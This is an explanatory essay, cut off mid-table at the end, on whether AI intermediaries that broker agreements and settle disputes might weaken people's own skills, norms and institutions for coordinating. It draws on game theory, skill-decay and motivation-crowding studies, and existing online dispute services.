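# Can a highly cooperative AI crowd out people's ability to coordinate on their own?

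## What would it mean for AI to crowd out people's ability to coordinate?

People who share a building, a workplace or a border have to make agreements, keep them, and settle disputes. AI systems now advise negotiators, draft compromises, bargain for firms and, in some settings, decide disputes. An AI intermediary is an AI system in any of these roles. Self-coordination is when people reach and keep agreements, and settle disputes, without an AI intermediary. AI would crowd out self-coordination if the availability of its help made people less able or less willing to coordinate on their own.

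*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defined a research field around helping individuals, both human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. A highly cooperative AI is one that does this well. The concern is that people who rely on such an AI in dispute after dispute may become worse at working out such improvements themselves, even if the AI does its job well.

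Suppose Marta practises the drums at night, and Joe, who lives in the flat below, gets up at five for work. Quarrels like this are common. Government News reported that two thirds of 4,500 Brisbane residents surveyed said a neighbour's behaviour had annoyed or bothered them.

Suppose Joe goes upstairs to talk to Marta. The first conversation goes badly because he is tired and she feels accused. A few days later he tries again and explains his shifts. Marta, who had no idea how thin the floor was, offers to stop at ten on weeknights, and he tells her that Fridays don't bother him. When she forgets in March, she apologises the next morning and he lets it go.

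Now suppose Joe describes the problem to the assistant on his phone instead. His assistant contacts Marta's, and the two systems compare calendars and propose no drums after ten from Sunday to Thursday. Joe and Marta each tap "accept". They have agreed to almost the same terms in a minute, without anyone raising their voice, but they have still never spoken to each other.

### Skills, norms and institutions

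The two versions differ mainly in what they leave behind, most obviously in individual skill. Citizens Advice, in *Complaining about your neighbour*, recommends telling the neighbour how the behaviour affects you and what would help, then listening and looking for a compromise. The British government's guide *Resolving neighbour disputes* suggests that people who dread the conversation write a letter that explains the problem clearly and sticks to the facts. Both assume that people can raise a grievance without making an accusation, listen, propose solutions, make concessions and apologise when something goes wrong. In the first version, Joe used most of these skills, some of them badly. In the second, he only had to describe his problem to an AI.

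Norms are expectations that people share, such as that neighbours take turns or that people keep promises even when it is inconvenient. No one can maintain a norm alone. The review essay *Beastly Neighbors* recounts how the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied disputes over straying cattle among ranchers and farmers in rural Shasta County, California, and found that residents settled them through informal norms rather than legal rules. It is unclear how far such norms carry over when people deal with each other through software. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on people and artificial agents, norms of reciprocity, trust and fairness often apply differently to machines, and people may feel that they owe a cooperative machine less in return. Experiments are needed to show whether agreeing to something by tapping a screen binds people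 in the same way as a promise made in person. The same review concludes that AI neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation.

Institutions are the organisations and procedures that people turn to when talking fails, such as tenants' associations, mediation services and courts. Singapore arranges them in an unusually explicit sequence. Under the *Community Disputes Management Framework* of its Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth, neighbours talk first, with help from local grassroots leaders if necessary. They can then apply for voluntary mediation. If one side refuses to come, an authorised agency can order both to attend. A tribunal hears the disputes that remain, and it can cope because most never reach it. Since September 2026, the power to order mediation has covered the whole country, as has a unit that can order people to stop severe noise. Yet Singapore's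 Ministry of Law conceded in *Nationwide enhancements to facilitate resolution of neighbour disputes* that good neighbourly relations "cannot be legislated or enforced into existence".

Dafoe and colleagues use a slightly different division, listing four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other parties, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and institutions, which include norms as the informal, decentralised kind. When the subject is loss, it helps to separate norms from formal institutions, because one can be strong without the other. A mediation centre can stay open in a city where neighbours don't trust each other, and Shasta County had strong norms that seldom needed a court. The layers also change at different speeds. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a position paper, contrasts AI updates that take days with new skills,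 routines, laws and cultural norms, which take weeks, months or years. A study that lasts an afternoon can detect a change in someone's skill or effort but is unlikely to detect the decline of a tenants' association.

### Why agreement takes work

The two neighbours need skill to reach an agreement even if it would leave them both better off. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why. In a social dilemma, everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each person has their own reason not to.

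The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. Joe now has a noisy hobby too, and each neighbour decides every night whether to hold back or make noise. The numbers below measure how good the night is for each of them. The second row describes a different game, chicken, in which both want to throw a party on the same Saturday.

| Game | Both hold back | One makes noise, the other holds back | Both make noise |
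|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (hobbies) | 3 each | 4 for the noisy one, 0 for the quiet one | 1 each |
| Chicken (parties) | 3 each | 6 for the host, 2 for the other | 0 each |

In the first game, each person does better by making noise, whatever the other does. If Marta is quiet, Joe gets 4 from noise and 3 from silence; if she is loud, he gets 1 from noise and 0 from silence. Marta faces the same payoffs, so both make noise and get 1, although both would have got 3 by staying quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that this argument only requires each player to know their own payoffs.

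Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both crash. The best choice now depends on what the other person does. If Marta insists on her party, Joe does better by giving way (2 rather than 0), because two sound systems at once would ruin both evenings. If she gives way, he does better by going ahead (6 rather than 3). Somebody should yield, but each would prefer it to be the other. With these numbers, the best arrangement is to take turns, which gives each of them an average of 4, compared with 3 if nobody ever held a party. Taking turns to give way is a form of reciprocity, since each concession is returned with another.

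An intermediary has to do more to secure cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma than in chicken. In chicken, a suggestion can be enough. If an AI proposes that Marta host this month and Joe the next, and each expects the other to follow the proposal, neither gains by ignoring it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a suggestion achieves nothing because each player still does better by defecting. For the players to cooperate, something has to change the payoffs, or they have to expect to meet again.

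Neighbours do expect that, and it is the main reason they can manage without a referee. Suppose Joe and Marta agree to keep quiet, and that if either breaks the agreement, both go back to making noise for good. Whoever cheats gains 1 point that night (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 points (1 instead of 3) on every later night. If *p* is the chance, after any given night, that there will be another, the expected number of later nights is *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 2*p*/(1 − *p*) is at least 1, that is, when *p* is at least one third. Game theorists call *p* the shadow of the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have used it to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why diners tip better in local restaurants.

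In theory, the argument fails if both neighbours know which night is the last. If Marta moves out on 30 June, neither has a reason to keep quiet on the 29th, so neither has one on the 28th, and so on back to the start. Real people rarely reason this way, and in long games of known length they tend to cooperate until close to the end. More importantly, repeated play makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two neighbours who both make noise every night are also in a stable position, because neither gains by going quiet alone. To reach the better arrangement, one has to make an offer and the other has to recognise it as an offer. The threat to go back to noise for good is also fragile, because a single forgetful evening would end the peace. An apology can prevent that if the other neighbour accepts it. So the mathematics shows that two people can sustain an agreement, but they need skills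 and norms to find it and repair it.

Maintaining an institution is itself a social dilemma. Suppose ten residents can each put £10 into a residents' association, and every pound produces £3 of benefit, shared equally among all ten. If everyone pays, each gets £30 of benefit for £10. But each person's own £10 returns only £3 to them, so a free rider, who keeps the £10 and still benefits from what the others put in, does better. The association lasts only while enough people pay anyway, and they have less reason to pay if they no longer expect to need it.

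### Five roles for an AI

How much of this work remains for people depends on the AI's role. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* presents a framework by negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch. They place the AI in front of a party as its agent, beside it, behind it, or between the parties as a mediator, with a different degree of authority in each position. None of the four can impose a result on both sides, so an arbitrator is needed as a fifth role. The five roles can be sorted by what they leave for Joe and Marta to do.

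| Role | What the AI does about the drums | What Joe and Marta still do |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggests to Joe what to ask for and what to offer | Raise the matter, talk, give ground, keep the terms |
| Coach | Rehearses the conversation with Joe and comments on his attempt | Everything in the dispute itself |
| Delegate | Bargains in Joe's place, within limits he sets | Set limits, accept or refuse the deal, keep it |
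| Mediator | Guides the exchange between them and proposes terms, but cannot impose any | State what they want, judge proposals, agree, keep the terms |
| Arbitrator | Considers both sides and imposes a binding result if they do not agree | Put their case and comply |

The City of Chandler's *Neighbor-to-Neighbor Mediation Program*, an Arizona scheme with human mediators, distinguishes the last two for its residents by explaining that a mediator guides the conversation, while a judge or an arbitrator imposes a decision. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use delegates to handle supplier deals (MIT Sloan, 2026). *Making Sense of Negotiation and AI* offers a simpler scale that runs from assistance through semi-automation to automation. That scale is useful for measuring how much of the work the machine does, but it doesn't show which part. The part matters because a delegate can make it unnecessary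 for two people to talk at all, while a mediator usually keeps them talking and may take over the search for a deal.

There is some evidence on that last point. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared how often AI and human mediators suggested trade-offs, in which one side gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more. The AI mediators averaged 0.38 on this measure and the human mediators 0.07. Where a dispute had plenty of room for such trades, the AI also brought sellers better results than human mediators did. This is a benefit, but it also means that the AI found more of the disputants' trade-offs for them. Joe's remark that Fridays don't bother him revealed a trade-off of this kind.

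One chatbot can act as coach, adviser and delegate in a single evening. It coaches Joe when he asks how to open the conversation, then advises him when he asks what cut-off time would be reasonable. It becomes his delegate when he asks it to write the message and deal with the reply. A survey question about whether people "use AI for disputes" would not distinguish between these roles.

### Displacement and the withdrawal test

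If Joe and Marta's whole building switches to the phone assistants, people will knock on each other's doors less. This is displacement, which means people coordinate unaided less often, whether or not they still could. Crowding out is the stronger claim that they would be less able or willing to coordinate unaided if they had to. The residents might still talk to each other as well as ever on the day the assistants fail, in which case there was displacement but no crowding out. Displacement is easy to observe by counting unaided settlements, but counting can't show whether people have lost an ability or willingness they may not be using.

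A withdrawal test can show whether AI help has crowded out people's ability to coordinate. Researchers give some people the help, take it away, and then check whether they coordinate worse than similar people who never had it. The test depends on this comparison, and two other plausible comparisons give wrong answers.

One alternative is to compare people's results before and after the help disappears. Suppose residents settle 90% of disputes with the AI and 60% once it is gone. The 30-point drop shows that the AI was useful, but it would appear even if the residents' own ability hadn't changed. The other alternative is to compare people with their earlier selves. Suppose the residents settled 60% of disputes before the AI arrived and 60% on their own after a year with it. This comparison would miss any skill they failed to acquire because of the AI, which also counts as a loss. If residents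 of a similar building without the AI went from 60% to 70% over the same year because they kept practising, then the help kept the first building's residents from gaining 10 points.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that ran this test on arithmetic and show how easily the comparison can go wrong. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After twelve problems, they removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for those who never had it. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so a skip was a sign of giving up. Counting skips separately helps distinguish people who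 can't solve a problem from people who give up on it. A study of neighbours would benefit from a similar measure that separates those who try to talk and fail from those who never try.

The gap was partly an artefact, however. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions, but such people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with the AI, so the AI group probably kept more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, with 667 people, Liu and colleagues screened everyone on a short test before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared when the AI did, in case the disruption alone hurt performance. The gap in correct answers shrank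 to 71% in the AI group against 77% in the control group, which was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping no longer was.

The loss of about six points after a quarter of an hour is a credible result about fractions, but whether anything similar happens to cooperation needs separate evidence. Cooperation is harder to test because, unlike fractions, it involves other people. If researchers take the AI away from Joe while everyone else in the building keeps theirs, they learn about Joe's skills but very little about the building's norms. To test norms, they would have to withdraw the AI from whole groups. To test institutions, they would have to withdraw it from whole towns and compare them with similar towns that never had it, which are becoming harder to find.

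### The composition trap

The first fractions experiment was flawed because the two groups no longer contained the same mix of people. The mix of disputes being compared can change in the same way, and outside the laboratory this is probably the most likely reason to see crowding out where there is none.

Suppose a town has 100 disputes a year, 80 easy and 20 hard. Without help, people settle 90% of the easy ones, or 72, and 30% of the hard ones, or 6, so their unaided settlement rate is 78%. Then an AI service arrives and handles 70 of the easy disputes. Of the 30 disputes left, people settle 9 of the 10 easy ones and 6 of the 20 hard ones, or 15 in total. Their unaided settlement rate has fallen from 78% to 50%, even though they are as skilled at settling disputes as before.

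The same error can also hide a real decline. If the AI service takes the 20 hard disputes instead, people are left with the 80 easy ones, and their rate rises to 90% with no change in ability. If their ability then declines and they settle only 80% of easy disputes, the town's figure is 80%, still slightly higher than the original 78%.

| Situation | Disputes left to people | Settled unaided | Rate |
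|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 easy, 20 hard | 78 | 78% |
| AI takes 70 easy disputes, skills unchanged | 10 easy, 20 hard | 15 | 50% |
| AI takes all hard disputes, skills unchanged | 80 easy | 72 | 90% |
| AI takes all hard disputes, skills decline | 80 easy | 64 | 80% |

Random assignment avoids this problem because it gives both groups the same mix of people and cases. Otherwise, researchers have to compare disputes of similar difficulty, which requires records of how hard each dispute was before anyone tried to settle it. Few neighbours keep such records. Even with them, there may be too few comparable cases to draw a firm conclusion. In the town where the AI takes the easy cases, we would expect people to settle 15 of the remaining 30 if their skills hadn't changed. If they settled only 12, the shortfall might be an early sign of crowding out, or it might be chance.

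## Why might help with cooperation weaken the ability to cooperate?

If a withdrawal test found crowding out in Joe and Marta's building, researchers would next need to find the cause, because only some causes stop when the AI is removed. At least six are plausible. People may lose skills they no longer use, or avoid failures they would have learned from. Disagreeing may become so easy that they stop compromising. They may credit the AI for each other's good behaviour. The community may have fewer mediators, volunteers and precedents to draw on. Finally, reliance on the AI may sustain itself once it begins.

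### Skills that people stop using

People keep up their skill at settling disputes through practice. If an AI settles disputes for them, they get less practice and the skill fades. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) expresses this as a learning rule. Under this rule, doing a task alone closes part of the gap between a person's skill and mastery, while doing it with AI closes much less of the gap, and repeated reliance on AI also wears skill away. The loss can stay hidden for some time, because people may still cope with routine cases while getting worse at hard or unfamiliar ones. Joe might still be able to ask Marta to play more quietly, but not know what to say when she replies that his alarm wakes her at five.

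The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "human enfeeblement" for the danger that people lose the know-how to run their own civilisation as machines take over the work. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, reinterprets this as a loss of the capacity to care, meaning to be involved with other people and to stake something on what matters. Rousse treats care as a set of skills that need exercise, including coordinating commitments through conversation. People maintain responsibility and build trust by making requests and promises, assessing whether others have kept their promises, repairing breakdowns and holding each other to account. If AI systems handle scheduling, communication and coordination, these practices may atrophy.

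In the phone version of the drum dispute, Joe and Marta each accept some terms, but Joe never makes a request and Marta never makes a promise. When Marta plays late in March, she has broken a rule in an app, and it is less obvious that she owes Joe an apology. Rousse also argues that people find out what they care about by putting it into words, so an assistant that drafts Joe's complaint may spare him the work of deciding what he minds. The argument is philosophical, and Rousse offers no data for it.

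Disuse should weaken people's skills more the longer they rely on the AI and the more disputes they hand over to it, so a delegate should do more harm than a coach. But quarrels with neighbours are only a small part of people's practice at cooperating. Joe makes requests, promises and apologies every day to his family and the people on his shift, and an AI would also have to take over much of that before he fell out of practice. I expect disuse to matter more for specialised skills such as chairing a mediation, which few people practise in everyday life.

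### Failures that people no longer have

Joe's first conversation with Marta went badly, and he did better the second time because he explained his shifts. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this kind of learning mathematically. In the model, people improve by getting feedback on their errors, and they get it only on tasks they do themselves.

People who still do all the talking can learn less if advice keeps them from failing. Suppose an adviser gives Joe such good opening lines that the first conversation succeeds. He has had some practice, but he hasn't found out what happens when he sounds accusing or how to recover from it. The better the adviser, the more of these lessons he misses. Beginners should lose the most, since they have the most errors left to learn from. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, even modest delegation can make a beginner permanently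 reliant, while an expert becomes so only with heavy delegation.

The weak point in this argument is that failure may be a poor way to learn cooperation. Marta may shut the door without saying why, and Joe may conclude only that talking to neighbours is unpleasant. Some failures also end the relationship, which leaves no chance to apply the lesson. Joe could learn more from a coach that lets him fail in rehearsal and explains what went wrong than from the real quarrel.

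### Disagreement that costs less

People make concessions partly because a deadlock is painful. If an AI can easily end the deadlock, they have less reason to concede, and some arbitrators give them a reason not to concede.

Suppose the building adopts a free AI arbitrator that splits the difference between the two sides' last offers. Joe wants the drums to stop at eight and Marta wants midnight, so the arbitrator would choose ten. If Joe first makes a friendly offer of nine, the arbitrator would choose half past ten. He would have to hear another half hour of drums and get nothing in return, unless Marta also made a concession. So each does better by holding firm and letting the AI decide.

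Neither party has lost any skill, so this effect should appear as soon as the arbitrator arrives and fade soon after it leaves. It could last longer if holding firm became a habit. Researchers who study labour disputes call a growing dependence on arbitration the narcotic effect.

A cheap arbitrator could also make agreement easier. If Joe and Marta both know that it will choose ten o'clock, neither gains much by arguing, and they can agree on ten when they meet on the stairs. An arbitrator that ignores their offers and considers only the circumstances would also stop rewarding extreme demands. But settling privately has to save them something. Human arbitration is slow and expensive, which gives people a reason to avoid it. If the AI takes a minute and is free, that reason almost disappears.

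### Good behaviour credited to the system

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes two competing companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting manufacturing process. If they rely on each other's word and both keep it, their chief executives begin to trust one another. If they sign a contract instead, each assumes the other complies only because of the contract, so they learn nothing about each other from the same behavior.

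The psychologists Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan simulated this situation in an experiment. The sociologist Robbins (2016) places their work in a body of research suggesting that constraints on behaviour increase trust in the short run but undermine it in the long run. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* likewise cites growing evidence that devices for enforcing cooperation can weaken people's own motivation to cooperate. Other researchers have found that constraints build trust. Robbins tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that constraints increase trust only to the extent that people attribute the other person's good behaviour to the situation. If so, people feel reassured by a constraint because they believe it produces the good behaviour, and that same belief leaves them dependent on it.

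Suppose Marta stops making noise at ten every night for a year. Joe can take this as evidence that she is considerate if she made the promise to him herself, but if an app logs the noise and reports her, it is evidence that the app works. If the app then disappeared, he might expect the worst of her, even though both of them are as skilled at negotiating as ever. The effect should be weaker when the AI only suggests terms and doesn't enforce them, because Marta then deserves the credit for keeping them. The AI might also get hostile neighbours to cooperate when they otherwise never would have, which would give them at least some good experience of each other.

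### What incentives do to motives

Economists have studied a related effect, motivation crowding, in which an incentive to behave well changes people's other motives for doing so. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed fifty experiments covering more than 26,000 people in 36 countries. They were testing the assumption, implicit in many economic models, that self-interest and social motives such as generosity, reciprocity and duty add up. If that were true, offering someone money to help would leave their wish to help unchanged.

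In one of these experiments, Irlenbusch and Ruchala asked 192 German students how much they would contribute to a joint project. The highest contributor received no bonus, a low bonus or a high one, depending on the condition.

| Bonus | Contribution if people were purely selfish | Contribution if motives simply added up | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| Low | 30 | 42 | 38 |
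| High | 50 | 62 | 53 |

The students gave 12 units more than selfish people would have when there was no bonus, but only 3 more when the bonus was high. The bonus still raised total contributions, so anyone who looked only at the total would have called it a success and missed the decline in goodwill. Similarly, an AI could raise the number of settled disputes while weakening people's own motives to settle them.

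Bowles and Polanía-Reyes identify four ways this can happen, and many studies fit more than one. In 49% of the studies, the incentive may have framed the situation as a business matter in which moral considerations did not apply. This may be why lateness rose when Israeli day-care centres fined parents who collected their children late. In 29%, the incentive may have made whoever imposed it look bad, for instance greedy or distrustful. In 25%, people may have resented being controlled. In 18%, the incentive may have changed what people learned. Someone who sees a neighbour do a paid favour can conclude that he did it for the money. If many people conclude this, they underestimate how many of their neighbours are generous, and generosity declines because people tend to copy what they think is common.

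All four could apply to an AI intermediary. A message from Joe's delegate might make Marta treat the drumming as a contract dispute, or think that Joe didn't consider her worth a visit. She might resent software that proposes when she should stop playing. Other residents might see her stop at ten and conclude that the app made her.

Yet incentives strengthened social motives in 31% of the studies. Cardenas had Colombian villagers play a game about a shared natural resource. Without a fine, they took 44% less than the amount that would have maximised their own earnings. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than the amount that would have maximised their earnings given the fine. Raising the fine had almost no further effect, so the fine seems to have worked as a reminder that the resource belonged to everyone. At Hokkaido University, students cooperated more when they knew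 that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though they faced no punishment themselves. Apparently they had wanted to cooperate but feared that others would exploit them. An AI that reliably dealt with the worst neighbours might likewise make the rest more willing to be generous.

Another result suggests that choosing not to use a tool can mean more when the tool is available. Fehr and Rockenbach gave German students money they could send to a partner, tripled whatever they sent, and let the partner decide how much to return. Some students could threaten to fine a partner who returned too little. Those who had this option but declined it earned 50% more than those who used it. By analogy, once everyone has an assistant that could handle the quarrel, Joe's decision to walk upstairs may impress Marta more than it would have before.

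These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI. Most of them changed what people stood to gain or lose, whereas an AI adviser that proposes taking turns doesn't offer payments or threaten fines. The results apply best to an AI that scores, reports or penalises people. Several of the experiments also found more crowding out among people who began with stronger social motives, which suggests that the most considerate residents would lose the most goodwill.

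### A shrinking common stock

When Joe and Marta work out their own deal, they also learn how thin the floors are and which compromises tend to last, and they may pass this on to the next tenant who buys a trumpet. If an AI gives them the deal, they may not learn these things or be able to share them.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People's efforts to learn produce both. An AI that gives personal recommendations reduces the need for this effort, so people sensibly put in less and, at first, make better decisions. But they also add less to general knowledge, and nobody takes the loss to others into account. As general knowledge shrinks, learning becomes even less rewarding.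 If people cut their effort readily enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. The paper cites declining activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and in the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace, as signs that AI is already reducing contributions to shared knowledge.

The shared resources that cooperation depends on include people as well as knowledge. In the experiment reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, AI mediators were significantly better than human ones at reducing negative emotion, but the humans were novices. A mediation centre might reasonably respond by giving the AI the simple cases. But novices learn on those cases, so in ten years the centre could be short of experts for the hard ones. Volunteers may also leave when fewer people seem to need them. Tocqueville and the political theorist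 Michael Taylor feared that a strong state would weaken voluntary cooperation in a similar way. And if every settlement stays in a private chat, other people can't use it as a precedent. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about collective memory, which people maintain by reconstructing shared events in conversation and may stop maintaining if they ask a chatbot instead.

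This kind of loss would happen slowly, but it would affect even people who never use the AI, because they too would have no mediator to turn to and no neighbour who remembers how the last quarrel ended.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) argues that the collapse in the knowledge model depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. It also disputes the model's assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and adds that people have long raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. Acemoglu and colleagues already consider a version in which AI generates some general knowledge. Their main results hold as long as AI is an imperfect substitute for human learning, but knowledge no longer falls to zero. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and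 never overlaps with the next. In real buildings, older residents who have seen many quarrels can advise newcomers.

The assumption about AI seems especially doubtful for disputes. A service that handles thousands of noise complaints could publish an anonymous record of which compromises lasted, something no residents' association has ever had. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better pooling of what people have learned always makes them better off. But published records would not replace mediators, because reading about settlements is not the same as running a mediation.

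### Lock-in

The losses described so far might reverse if people went back to settling their own disputes. Lock-in occurs when they don't go back because the losses have made the AI more attractive. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, this depends on how people decide when to delegate. If someone always delegates the same share of tasks, their skill settles at one level. With the model's standard settings, on a scale from 0 to 1, that level is 0.82 for someone who delegates a tenth of tasks and 0.33 for someone who delegates half. If people instead delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no reliance and no skill with total reliance. Small initial differences can determine which one a person reaches, and a better AI makes the second more likely.

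A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how this works. Suppose the residents' skill next period is 0.9 times their current skill plus 0.1 times the share of disputes they handle unaided. They use the AI whenever its quality exceeds their skill, but still handle a tenth of disputes themselves. They start with a skill of 0.8 and the AI has a quality of 0.7, so nobody uses it. Then an update raises the AI's quality to 0.9, and they switch. After one period their skill is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

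| Periods since the update | No update | AI stays at 0.9 | AI returns to 0.7 after one period | AI returns to 0.7 after two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

If the AI's skill falls back to 0.7 after one period, the residents' skill is still higher at 0.73, so they go back to settling their own disputes and recover. If it falls back after two periods, their skill is down to 0.67, so they keep using the same AI that they once ignored. This is hysteresis, a change that does not reverse when its cause is removed.

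Even in the toy model, the residents can escape the trap. If the AI vanished after ten periods, they would have to practise, and their skill would be back above 0.7 after eight more periods. They could also avoid the trap by always handling three quarters of disputes themselves. Their skill would then never drop below 0.75, and they would stop using the AI as soon as its quality returned to 0.7. The result also requires short-sighted residents, who compare the AI with their own skill today and ignore the value of staying in practice.

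Norms can also lock in. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe two stable kinds of society. In one, people have strong civic motives, and the authorities make little use of incentives because they would add little. In the other, incentives are so widespread that there is little point in cultivating civic motives. A building's residents could settle into either pattern. If everyone else sends a delegate, Joe may achieve little by knocking on doors, however good he is at it.

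### A critical threshold?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go further and estimate a level of AI capability beyond which human skill collapses. They start from three assumptions: learning requires some existing skill, it requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. If *H* is human skill and *D* is the share of work that people delegate, both between 0 and 1, skill changes at the rate

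α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first part is learning, which stops if people delegate everything. The second is forgetting, which grows with delegation. The small number ε represents the ability to relearn from almost nothing. Delegation rises when the AI is more capable than the person, and faster when others delegate too.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people following these rules, with random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. They therefore put the threshold at about 0.85. Requiring people to do a fifth of tasks without AI raised their average skill at a capability of 0.90 from 0.16 to 0.31.

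The data behind the model provide little evidence about whether such a threshold exists. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, but they fitted each rate to a single observed decline, which is always possible. Some of the declines are rough conversions. For example, they treat 38% of pilots failing certain tasks as a 38% loss of ability. The skill equation also closely fitted mathematics scores from 15 countries. However, that test took delegation as given, using internet adoption data as a stand-in, so it could not show whether falling skill leads people to delegate more, the feedback that produces the collapse. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

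GPT-4 passed 0.85 in March 2023 on their measure, which averages AI scores on knowledge, coding, medical and legal tests relative to human experts, so long-term studies could already look for the collapse. Recovery is equally uncertain, because nobody knows the right value of ε for settling disputes. In their simulations, recovery takes 28 units of time if ε is 0.25 and 78 if it is 0.01. The value may be fairly high for someone like Joe, who can learn from any neighbour who still knows how to settle disputes, and much lower in a building where no one does.

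## How far do AI systems already broker agreements and settle disputes?

A building where neighbours settle everything through their phones is still hypothetical. The formal services running in 2026 mostly handle refunds, supplier contracts and small construction claims, and the busiest of them grew by using fixed rules rather than AI. People also ask chatbots about quarrels with partners and friends, probably far more often than they use any formal service, but those conversations leave no case records. With formal services, we can at least see what the machine does, who can refuse it, and what the operator measured afterwards.

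### Forerunners that ran on rules

*(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026) says that eBay's Resolution Centre handled about 60 million disputes a year at its peak. The figure comes from a law firm rather than an official count, but the system was clearly very large. A buyer whose parcel never arrived picked the problem from a menu. Software notified the seller, suggested standard remedies such as a refund, and let the two exchange messages. If they still disagreed, eBay decided the case under terms both had accepted when they joined, and the loser could appeal only to eBay. The software relied on menus, form letters and fixed rules, and Colin Rule, who ran the system, has said that it closed about 90% of cases without any staff.

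Most of these buyers and sellers were strangers who would never deal with each other again, so eBay had little self-coordination to crowd out. Rule later compared how much people bought before and after their first dispute. Most bought more afterwards, including many who had lost. The exceptions were people whose cases took more than six weeks. This is good evidence that quick settlement keeps customers, but it doesn't show whether those customers became worse at complaining to a shop that had no resolution centre.

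British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016, leaves much more to the parties. The public tribunal hears small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars and disputes in jointly owned housing, so a noise complaint like Joe's could end up there. Claimants start with the Solution Explorer, a free online questionnaire that explains the law and offers template letters to send to the other side. If the letter fails, the claimant applies to the tribunal and the two sides get a chance to negotiate. A human case manager then tries to mediate. If that fails too, a human tribunal member decides the case, usually from written submissions. A court can enforce the decision, and the loser can ask the province's Supreme Court to review it. The person the claim is against cannot opt out, because ignoring the claim leads to a decision by default.

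The Solution Explorer is a decision tree that human experts wrote. Of the five roles, it fills the adviser's, and its first piece of advice is often to contact the other person. The tribunal handles thousands of claims a year and surveys its users about how it treated them, but these surveys can't replace a withdrawal test.

Another old technique removes the conversation. In the automated negotiation that Duncan and colleagues describe, each side confidentially enters the figures it would accept, and an algorithm checks whether the ranges overlap. Suppose a homeowner would settle a claim for as little as $6,000, and the builder would pay up to $7,000. The software can announce a deal at $6,500 without disclosing either limit. Neither side has to bluff, and if the attempt fails, their figures stay confidential. But neither side finds out why the other valued the claim as it did.

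### An arbitrator that drafts and a human who signs

Generative AI reached formal arbitration in November 2025. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a tool for two-party construction disputes in which both sides agree to skip a hearing. The association, a non-profit that has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, trained the tool on its own past construction awards.

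Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays $2,500, refundable only if the other side declines the process.

| Stage | Who acts | Business days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to the process and responding | Respondent | 10 |
| Evidence and argument | Claimant | 10 |
| Evidence and argument in answer | Respondent | 10 |
| Reply | Claimant | 10 |
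| Checking the AI's summaries | Both | No fixed number |
| Award | AI drafts, human arbitrator decides | 5 |

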